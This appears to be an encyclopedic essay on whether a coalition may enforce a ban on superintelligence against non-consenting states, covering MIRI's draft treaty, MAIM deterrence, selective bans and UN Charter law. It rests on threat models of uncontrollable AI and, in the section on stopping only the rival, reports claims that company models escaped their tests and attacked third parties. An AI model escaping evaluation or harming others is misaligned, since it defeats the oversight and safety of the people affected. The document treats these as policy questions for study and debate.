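# Legitimacy and consent objections to unilateral enforcement of AI nonproliferation

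## What it means to forbid AI development in other countries

AI nonproliferation is policy meant to keep more states or groups from acquiring or building the most dangerous AI. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Some people who fear superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, want governments to stop its development everywhere, including in countries that never agreed to stop. Critics who raise legitimacy and consent objections may accept that the danger is real, but they doubt that it entitles one state or bloc of states to give orders to the rest.

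Suppose a coalition has agreed to halt the training of the most capable AI systems. Its intelligence services learn that a country outside the coalition is finishing a data centre with fifty thousand AI chips, enough to train such a system. The coalition tells that country's government to shut the site down. The government answers that it signed nothing, that the site is on its own land and that it has broken no promise. The last claim is correct, because the country is a non-party, a state that has not joined the agreement.

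If the coalition proceeds anyway, it engages in unilateral enforcement, which is coercion by one state or bloc without either the target's consent or the UN Security Council's authorisation. The term applies to a coalition of forty states as well as to a single great power, because the target has not signed the coalition's agreement. Council authorisation would make a difference because every state agrees to accept the Council's decisions when it joins the United Nations.

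### What the coalition can do

The mildest measure is for the coalition's companies to stop selling chips, chipmaking machines, or rented time on chips elsewhere. The site keeps running on the hardware it has, but its owner cannot enlarge it or replace what fails. This is more restrictive than it sounds because a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), and a handful of suppliers make the memory and lithography machines those factories need.

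Sanctions put pressure on a government without touching the data centre itself. The coalition can freeze the government's foreign accounts, ban trade in goods that have nothing to do with computing, and refuse visas to officials and engineers. These measures work by causing harm elsewhere until the government gives way, and much of that harm falls on people who had no say in the project.

With cyber sabotage, the coalition begins to do damage inside the target country. Attackers might corrupt a training run so that the finished model is useless, or wreck a data center's cooling system. The attack need not kill anyone, and the target may not know for months who was responsible, or even whether it was sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which rival powers slow each other's AI projects by threatening this kind of sabotage. According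 to the paper, the arrangement is stable only while each side can monitor and sabotage the other's projects, and its drawbacks include the risk of escalation.

Seizure comes next. It can mean customs officers in a transit port confiscating a crate of chips that the target paid for, or soldiers invading the country to occupy the data centre.

Air strikes destroy the building and its chips, kill people who work there and perhaps people who live nearby, and risk retaliation. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, Barnett notes, while a few can run the finished model, and outsiders may have no way to verify that every copy is gone. Bombing the site after training has ended could therefore achieve very little, so an enforcer that relies on strikes has to act before the dangerous system exists, based on a forecast of what the site would produce.

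When the coalition refuses to sell or imposes sanctions, it mostly withholds things its own members control, whereas sabotage, seizure and bombing interfere with things that belong to the target. Most people think a shopkeeper needs much less of an excuse to turn a customer away than to break into the customer's house. Not everyone accepts that this rough distinction holds here, since a country with no other supplier may find a refusal to sell about as confining as a blockade.

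### "Nobody may build it" and "nobody but us may build it"

The coalition's order is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more than the choice of weapon. The order could be a general ban that also binds the coalition, or a selective ban that forbids others to develop AI while leaving the coalition free to do so.

A general ban rests on the claim that AI is, for now, too dangerous for anyone to have. The enforcer accepts the same restrictions as the target, which gives outsiders at least some evidence that it believes its own warning. Justifying a selective ban also requires claiming that the enforcer would handle the technology more safely than the target would, and that the rest of the world can tolerate the power the enforcer would gain. The target has good reason to doubt both of these additional claims.

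The case for a selective ban depends on which danger the enforcer fears. If the fear is misuse, such as a terrorist group getting help with a biological weapon, then it matters who holds the system, and a selective ban is at least consistent. If the fear is loss of control, meaning that even the system's makers cannot steer it, then the danger is the same whichever country builds it. An enforcer might bomb a foreign site because nobody knows how to control superintelligence, yet keep building one at home. Its reason for the strike applies equally to its own laboratories. It can reply that its engineers are more careful, or that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and it had better be somebody trustworthy. Those replies might be true, but they are new claims, and the original warning is not evidence for them.

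Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt, compare an internationally coordinated moratorium with a "US National Project", in which the United States races ahead and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They trace the second scenario to essays by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. They list international legitimacy among the advantages of the moratorium and the breaking of international norms among the disadvantages of the national project. They rate the risk of war as low for the moratorium and high for the national project. These are the judgements of two people with a declared preference, though it is hard to see how anyone would rank the national project as the more legitimate of the two.

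A ban that applies to every state can still give some states more power than others. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) binds the United States and China along with everyone else, but those two start as the only members of the council that governs it. An enforcer that accepts its own prohibition avoids the charge of hypocrisy, but it still has to explain why it gets to decide.

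### Legal, legitimate and justified

People who argue about enforcing a ban on AI development in other countries often shift between three questions without noticing. The first is whether an act is legal under existing international law, which for armed force means above all the UN Charter. The second is whether an actor has legitimacy, meaning the right to make and enforce a rule, so that others have reason to respect it. The third is whether the act is morally justified all things considered, including its consequences and the alternatives.

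*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, gives the standard account of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Having the right to rule means that the institution's agents are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that the people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them or at least not to interfere. Such reasons hold whatever people think of a particular rule. For example, a club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even a rule she thinks is silly.

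The coalition can show that it is right about the danger without showing that it has any authority. Suppose it convinces the government in the opening case that superintelligence would be a catastrophe. The government then has an excellent reason to close its data centre, but that reason is the catastrophe itself, and it would be just as good if the warning had come from someone with no authority.

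Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. If people supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none, and they need institutions to make progress toward justice. An enforcer can fairly argue that a flawed regime deserves support for the same reason. But Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally do not wield coercive power themselves. They contrast the legitimacy of such bodies with a much stronger notion that philosophers usually reserve for the state, which includes a right to use coercion to secure compliance and to keep other actors out of the institution's domain. A coalition that would bomb a foreign country to enforce a ban claims the right to coerce that country. If the ban is selective, the coalition also comes close to claiming the right to keep others out.

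The answers to the three questions can differ, and the war over Kosovo is the usual example. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council authorisation to stop its forces' attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an expert panel set up on Sweden's initiative, concluded in 2000 that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from a long oppression. A committee of the British House of Commons reached a similar verdict, but used the word "moral" instead of "legitimate". The barrister Mark Littman agreed in *Kosovo* that the war was unlawful, and observed that the committee had contradicted the ministers who took Britain into it. Governments seldom defend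 their use of force as "illegal but moral" at the time, and the defence secretary, George Robertson, had said on 25 March 1999 that NATO was acting within international law.

The commission called the war "legitimate" because of the victims' suffering and the lack of other options. These are reasons to think the war was justified, but they do not show that NATO had a right to make rules for Yugoslavia. In the terms defined above, the commission found the war illegal but justified, and did not address the question of authority. Similarly, someone who takes the car keys from a drunk stranger does the right thing but gains no right to make rules for other drivers. Justification may be enough for a single rescue. But a ban on superintelligence is a standing rule, which Scher and colleagues expect might have to last for decades, and whoever enforces it will claim a right to be obeyed long after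 any one emergency has passed.

### Consent of governments and consent of people

The simplest source of authority would be agreement, which in international law ordinarily means state consent, a government's agreement to be bound. The government in the opening case says it never gave that consent.

Buchanan and Keohane deny that state consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, so it is unclear how their consent could confer a right to rule over those citizens. Buchanan and Keohane also find it insufficient to count only the consent of democratic states. Even if a dictator cannot bind his people to a treaty, it does not follow that an enforcer can ignore his refusal, since his people have not given a foreign air force permission to bomb them.

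The people affected also live in more than one country. Those beside the data centre would suffer most from a strike, and their neighbours across the border might suffer from a war. If the fears about superintelligence are correct, everyone alive has a stake in whether the site trains its model, and nearly all of them are foreigners to the government that decides. Some advocates of a halt accept that the agreement of the public matters as well as that of governments. A public statement in late 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". But a population's consent is much harder to verify than a government's signature on a treaty, and both the coalition and the government it threatens can claim to speak for people whom neither has asked.

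### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

No coalition like the imagined one exists yet, but the two countries that could lead it have begun to talk. The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, in the view of the former US official Chris McGuire, whom VOA quotes in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. At a summit in Washington in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who gave that account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, added that the two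 countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" but, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), offered no details. (His administration says "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing is not specifically about superintelligence as defined here.)

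The United States and China have announced no limits on how capable a system either may build, and they have claimed no joint authority over third countries. They also disagree about who should write the rules. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), while Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre, as its foreign ministry said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington refuses to sell China its most advanced chips; according to Bessent, the best it will license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November it extended its limits on advanced chips to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling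 continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan interprets American policy as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while keeping the lead. If he is right, the policy is much closer to a mild selective ban than to a general one.

### Four positions

Defenders of enforcement argue that a coalition may compel a state that refuses to stop AI development, because one holdout could endanger everyone. Critics who appeal to sovereignty and international law reply that a state is bound only by rules it has accepted or that the Security Council has imposed, and that a powerful neighbour's fear creates no further obligation. Other objections come from governments and writers who speak for the states that would be excluded, which would be bound by restrictions they had no real part in making. They argue that a ban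 would lock in the leaders' advantage and deny everyone else the benefits of the technology. A fourth group thinks coercion can be legitimate, provided that the states subject to the rules share in making them and the enforcers obey them too.

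## The case for enforcing a ban without every state's consent

Defenders of enforcement have a ready answer to the government that says it never consented to a ban. Nobody outside its borders consented to the danger from its data centre either. Their case for overriding its refusal comes down to four premises:

1. Superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone.
2. No state has a right to impose that danger on the rest of the world.
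3. Those in danger may use necessary and proportionate means to stop it.
4. Waiting until every state agrees lets the least cautious state decide for all.

If all four are true, a coalition may enforce a ban against a state that never accepted it.

### What the premises rest on

The claim that superintelligence endangers everyone is a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist, and the people who make it differ in how sure they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will kill everybody, including themselves. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call AI development "a race to suicide". Scher and colleagues share the worry but base their proposal on a much weaker claim. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable,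 and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. A minority of respondents, 38 percent, estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

How much a refusal should count depends on whether extinction is nearly certain or has a 10 percent chance. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a government that understood the facts would have no reason to build, so a refusal can only come from a mistake. They imagine that a leader who refuses believes AI has a 95 percent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. At 10 percent, though, a government could understand the evidence and still accept the odds, perhaps because it hopes to cure diseases or catch up with richer countries. The coalition and the government would then disagree about how much risk is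 worth taking, which evidence about AI could not settle.

This is why the argument needs its claim about rights. People may gamble with their own lives, but most of us think they may not gamble with a stranger's, however good the odds. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already require strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for instance, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But countries regularly expose one another to smaller dangers, through pollution, reactors near borders and nuclear arsenals, and few people think each of these entitles the neighbours to attack. The principle therefore needs a threshold, and a real chance of human extinction would presumably pass any threshold. The principle also applies to every state, including the United States and China, which are closer than any others to imposing this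 danger.

The permission to use force extends the ordinary right to defend oneself and others. In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested that countries should be ready to "destroy a rogue data center by airstrike", as quoted by Futurism. The book's website also says that if a state presses ahead despite international pressure, the treaty's members may have to use military force, and that saving the human race ought to justify even a war if that state chooses to escalate. Yudkowsky and Soares want the members to state the threat plainly in advance, so that no government miscalculates and the members never have to carry it out.

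Requiring the force to be proportionate does little to restrain anyone who accepts the premise about danger. With about eight billion people alive, an air strike that kills 200 reduces expected deaths if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in forty million. Almost any strike would pass that test. The calculation changes if the target has nuclear weapons, or if the strike leads other governments to hide their projects, but those risks vary from case to case. Most of the restraint has to come from requiring the force to be necessary, which means the enforcer must show that the targeted site would produce superintelligence and that nothing milder would stop it.

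One argument against waiting for unanimity is that it is unlikely even if almost every state is willing to sign. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 percent chance of signing a ban, the chance that all of them would sign is 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14 percent. Most of those countries could not build superintelligence if they tried, so the ban needs fewer signatures than this calculation assumes, but one capable holdout is enough to defeat it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, Scher and colleagues think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

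That is a good reason not to give every state a veto, but it does not show who should decide instead. There are many arrangements between unanimity and a self-appointed coalition, including a majority vote. The four premises would also permit anyone in danger to act. If they justify the coalition in sabotaging a foreign data centre, they would also justify a small country with skilled hackers in sabotaging an American one.

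### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement turns the argument into a set of rules. It is a general ban, and its main rule limits the training of AI models, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers through a huge number of arithmetic operations. The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ceiling for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10^23.

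These limits would stop work that is already routine. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft also lets people keep up to sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them at half speed would take two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. If the fifty thousand chips in the opening case were H100s running at the same speed, the site could reach the upper limit in about eleven hours.

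Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues describe their proposed limits as guesses, deliberately set low. They also expect the right limits to change, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The official who runs the coalition's technical body could therefore lower the limits immediately, for thirty days, without waiting for the governing council. A non-party would be subject to a limit that it had not accepted and that could be tightened immediately.

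In Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their territory from developing it, and to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against its development in non-party states. The draft bars non-parties from owning AI chips or factories that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

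Scher and colleagues modelled this article on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but made it considerably stronger. In the corresponding NPT article, the nuclear powers promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea acquired them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think the world could survive those failures but not even one involving superintelligence, so they want members to act against outsiders as well as refuse to help them.

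### Who may attack whom

Under Article XII, any member may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or on facilities that directly support AI development. The target can be a state or any other actor, inside or outside the treaty. The member must have "credible evidence" that the target is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits, or imminently intends to. Strictly speaking, a state cannot violate a treaty it never signed, so this condition can apply to non-members only if the limits bind everyone, which the government in the opening case denies.

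Under the draft's definitions, members are to assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is seeking superintelligence, so no separate evidence of that aim is needed. A training run a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's would therefore be enough for the article to cover a site, although an attack would still have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

A member must normally try other measures first. The draft lists trade restrictions and economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It requires an appeal to the Council but not the Council's agreement, so a member could fail to get a resolution and strike anyway. The draft also waives these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because a large site can complete a forbidden run in half a day, a government could usually call its case time-sensitive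 without much difficulty. In practice the coalition might have more time, since assembling fifty thousand chips takes far longer than using them.

Article XII does place real limits on the attacker:

- It must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the attack as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, changing the government or pursuing wider military aims.
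- It must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that explains the action, identifies the targets and gives the conditions for stopping.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

A government that honoured all of this would behave better than many that have gone to war. But the attacker judges its own evidence, because it needs nobody's approval beforehand. The governing council reviews the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus and begins with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself. Only members can use the dispute procedure, so a non-party whose data centre was bombed by mistake would have no way to complain under the treaty. It also would not be bound by the members'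 promise to one another not to retaliate for a measured Protective Action.

Scher and colleagues base their Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Whether that right extends so far is legally disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares publish nearly the same article in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website, and say they are not well versed in international law.

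The historical precedents give only weak support for enforcing a ban against a state that never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010 and that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it had failed to comply with UN weapons inspectors. These cases show that states do attack weapons programmes. But Iran had joined the NPT and Iraq was subject to a UN inspection regime, so the attackers could at least accuse them of breaking an obligation. The coalition would have to justify attacking a state that never signed anything by the danger alone.

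### A treaty that a state cannot fully leave

Article XV gives each member the right to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording is standard in arms control, as is a notice period, here twelve months. During those months, the departing state must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties. After withdrawing, the state can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence suggests that it is working towards superintelligence.

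Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for enforcing a ban without every state's consent. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then came under UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and North Korea had accepted the Council's authority by joining the United Nations. The sanctions also failed to stop its weapons programme, as Scher and colleagues admit.

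Article XV follows from the enforcers' premises, though it may look like a trap. They hold that a state becomes liable to attack by endangering others, whether it signed and left, signed and cheated, or never signed. The ban would therefore apply to a government whether or not it joined. Membership would determine only whether it had chips, supervised access to AI and a hearing when it disagreed with the other members.

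### Inducements and penalties for non-parties

In a reply to critics who say a treaty is useless if some countries stay out, MIRI agrees with most of their concerns about non-parties. It says a single reckless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's restraint. Non-parties could also attract the few researchers able to advance the field, host secret work for members, and undercut companies that pay for safety. Monitoring even a harmless non-party would cost money.

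The preferred solution is to get these countries to join. Members would be able to use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the costs, and the founders, including the United States and China, would pay for much of the early monitoring. This could appeal to a small country with no chip industry and no prospect of building superintelligence.

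MIRI wants holding out to become "a visible, difficult, losing bet". The coalition would deny non-parties chips and the machines to make them, restrict their supplies of raw materials, and ban imports of AI services developed there. It would also sabotage prohibited research and warn scientists that they could be arrested if they moved abroad to continue it. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the country's hardware.

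The plan might well work, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and existing chips wear out. But the better it works, the weaker a signature is as evidence of consent. A government that joins because it wants access to the clusters has agreed in the ordinary sense, but one that joins to avoid losing its chips, its export markets and perhaps its data centres has come closer to giving in. Nobody treats every treaty signed under pressure as worthless. Still, a coalition that had used such pressure could not cite its long list of members as evidence that the world had freely accepted its authority.

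### Proposals to stop only the rival

Other writers have wanted their own side to keep building AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever led in it a decisive military advantage, and that "the United States must win". He too wanted a nonproliferation regime, but he thought that only American leadership could realistically produce one. Dario Amodei also favoured a lead for the democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Scher and colleagues class that essay with plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents".

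This way of thinking already had a following in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, American policy circles took up the idea that human-level AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. To them, it seemed to follow that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from winning. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a milder view. It proposes, among other things, extending the American lead to allow more time for managing the risks and to gain leverage in international negotiations. On that view the lead is a means to an agreement, but the countries that fall behind have to trust the leader to use it that way.

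Jacob Stokes goes further in one respect, because he discusses the use of force. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he considers what the United States should do about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He recommends that Washington run a simulated crisis to work out when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes clear that he objects to China having AGI before America does, rather than to anyone having it at all.

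The press reported this as a call for bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes considering sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and then missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option. Considering these options is not the same as recommending them, and the report it quotes also calls for diplomatic channels with China and warns against both unmanaged competition and unrealistic hopes of cooperation. Even so, Stokes thinks Washington should work through in advance an attack on another great power's computers, whose purpose would be to preserve a lead.

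The four premises cannot justify an attack of that kind, because they apply to an American laboratory as much as to a Chinese one. A selective ban needs a further premise:

5. The enforcer's own development is safe, and it will not abuse the power it gains.

The people best placed to vouch for the safety of a democratic lead in AI have not done so. Amodei, whose company would share that lead, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. TechRadar adds that American companies' models have frequently escaped their tests and attacked third parties. This does not show that Chinese developers would be more careful, but it makes it difficult to argue that the danger justifies bombing a foreign laboratory while work at home continues.

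The promise not to abuse power gets harder to believe as that power grows. A Lawfare article examines Aschenbrenner's claim that a superintelligent system could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The article leaves open whether he is right, but if he is, the first nuclear power with such a system would soon be the only one left. It could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world. Aschenbrenner gives this kind of advantage as the reason America has to win, but it is an equally good reason for everyone else to fear an American victory.

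Stokes himself argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. A defender of the selective ban might use this argument to show that other countries have less to fear from an American lead, but it would also weaken the case for attacking China to prevent a Chinese lead, since America would have less to fear from one.

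The remaining argument is that of the lesser evil. If somebody is going to build superintelligence whatever happens, it may be better for a democracy with courts and elections to do so than a one-party state. Many people in democracies find this persuasive, but the other side can also use it to justify force. TechRadar asks whether China, if it had reason to fear American AGI, would be justified in bombing American data centres. Anyone who answers no has to explain why America's confidence in its own good intentions should count for more than China's.

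### A prediction that rivals will sabotage each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, contains another influential proposal that often appears alongside these but makes a different kind of claim. The paper argues that the great powers are already in a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and end by bombing data centres. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

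The case for enforcing a ban without every state's consent is mainly a prediction about what frightened governments will do. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends this prediction on practical grounds, arguing that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most AI laboratories have lax security. The article also predicts that states acting to preserve themselves will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own citizens and to other governments. Even if they succeed, that would not make the sabotage legitimate, because governments have justified many things to their citizens that they had no right to do.

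The debate over MAIM has mostly been about whether it accurately predicts how states will behave. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the thesis into premises and gives the first a probability of about 70 percent, on the expectation that China will become much more aware of what is at stake. One reason it gives for doubt is that even a superintelligent system might not overcome nuclear deterrence, in which case a rival would have less cause to panic. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reject the analogy with nuclear deterrence and warn of confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, because the weapons might be more powerful and the rules much less clear. None of these arguments about how states will behave establishes whether a state that sabotages its rival acts rightfully.

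MAIM could still benefit the world. If fear of sabotage kept both sides from racing, fewer people might die than under any available alternative. But defending a particular act of sabotage as rightful would require the enforcers' premises about danger and self-defence. Under those premises, sabotage would be permissible only where it was necessary and proportionate, and the rival could use it on the same terms.

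## The case from sovereign equality and the law

The government in the opening case could accept everything the enforcers claim about the danger and still object that they have no legal power to act on it. Its objection rests on three rules of international law. States are legally equal and may not use force against one another. A treaty binds only the states that join it. A state has no duty to limit its armaments beyond what it has agreed to.

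### The rules a non-party can cite

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". This means that states have equal legal standing whatever their size or power, so China, for example, has no right to give Luxembourg orders. Under Article 2(4), members must not use or threaten force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence".

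An air strike on the data centre is plainly force. Most international lawyers read Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter as a general ban on force with a few exceptions. It rules out force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other manner inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The coalition might reply that a raid which takes no territory and topples no government leaves the target's integrity and independence intact, and MIRI's draft treaty, which forbids annexation and regime change, would support this argument. But the raid could still fall under the last clause. Article 2(4) also bans threats. Yudkowsky and Soares want the treaty's members to warn holdouts in advance that they may attack, and that warning is also unlawful if the attack would be.

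Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the coalition's treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. The number of members makes no difference. If 192 countries ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and the 193rd completes one ten times that size, it has broken no promise, because the other 192 made their promises to one another.

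A ban could also bind outsiders if it became customary international law, which applies even to countries that never signed a treaty. A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they regard it as law. But a new ban would have no such practice behind it, and a state that objects from the start and keeps objecting is usually exempt from a customary rule. The UN Charter makes a separate exception for non-members in Article 2(6), which directs the UN to ensure that they act on the Charter's principles so far as peace and security require. That power belongs to the UN, though, and a group of states cannot acquire it by writing a separate treaty.

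The Vienna Convention also complicates the plan to make holdouts sign. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state consented to it because of a threat or use of force that violated the Charter. A government that joined because the coalition threatened to bomb its data centre could later argue that the treaty had been void from the start.

The rule about armaments comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. In the early 1980s the United States armed the rebels known as the contras, mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. It justified this partly by claiming that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice (1986, para. 269) declined to consider whether the build-up was excessive. It held that international law limits a state's armaments only by "such rules as may be accepted by the State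 concerned", by treaty or otherwise, and that this applies to every state.

If a forbidden model counts as a weapon, paragraph 269 covers it, and a non-party may build it until it agrees not to. Arguing that the model is not a weapon would not help the coalition, because training it would then be industrial policy. The International Court of Justice also held that domestic policy belongs to each state alone, provided it violates no international obligation, and that every state has a fundamental right to choose its own economic system. The need for consent extends even to nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building the bomb.

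The comparison is open to challenge. The judgment formally binds only the two countries in the case, and the United States refused to take part in the later stages because it denied that the Court had jurisdiction. The judges were also thinking about an army, which does what its government orders. They had no reason to consider a device that its owner might be unable to control and that might kill people in every country, including the owner's. A future court could decide that paragraph 269 was never meant to cover such a device. Until one does, the coalition would have to argue for an exception to a rule that the Court stated without exceptions.

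### A promise the target never made

In Article XII of the draft treaty, members promise not to retaliate for another member's "measured" strike. They also agree that a strike meeting the article's conditions is neither an act of aggression nor a justification for using force.

A promise among treaty members not to respond to each other's strikes on non-parties could be valuable. Suppose the United States bombs a site in a non-party that is friendly with China. China's promise makes a war between China and the United States less likely. But the bombed country has promised nothing, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members cannot promise on its behalf. It may still call the strike aggression, demand compensation, complain to the Security Council, defend itself and ask for help from any ally outside the treaty.

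The clause may not even hold between the members. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's obligations to the UN prevail over its obligations under any other treaty, so the Charter's ban on force would override a promise to tolerate an unlawful strike. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it, and the prohibition of aggression is the standard example. The coalition would answer that its strikes are self-defence and therefore not aggression. It may be right, but the attackers' agreement to call the strikes self-defence is not evidence that they are.

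Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council use force to keep the peace, as a precedent for Article XII. But Article XII would give that power to any member that thinks it has credible evidence, whereas under Chapter VII other states on the Council can refuse.

### Exceptions to the ban on force

Consent is the easiest exception to apply. A government may invite foreign forces to destroy, for example, an illegal data centre in a province it does not control. The International Court of Justice accepted this in the Nicaragua case, but held that an opposition group's request is not enough, since otherwise any state could intervene anywhere at any time. So the coalition could not rely on an appeal from the country's scientists, or from a party that had campaigned for a halt and lost the election.

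Members of the treaty may have consented in advance to strikes on themselves. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the assembly of member governments has to decide on such an intervention, whereas under Article XII a single member could decide to strike. A state might also withdraw its consent while the aircraft were on their way. In 2005 the Court held that Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any particular formality, although that consent did not rest on a treaty like this one.

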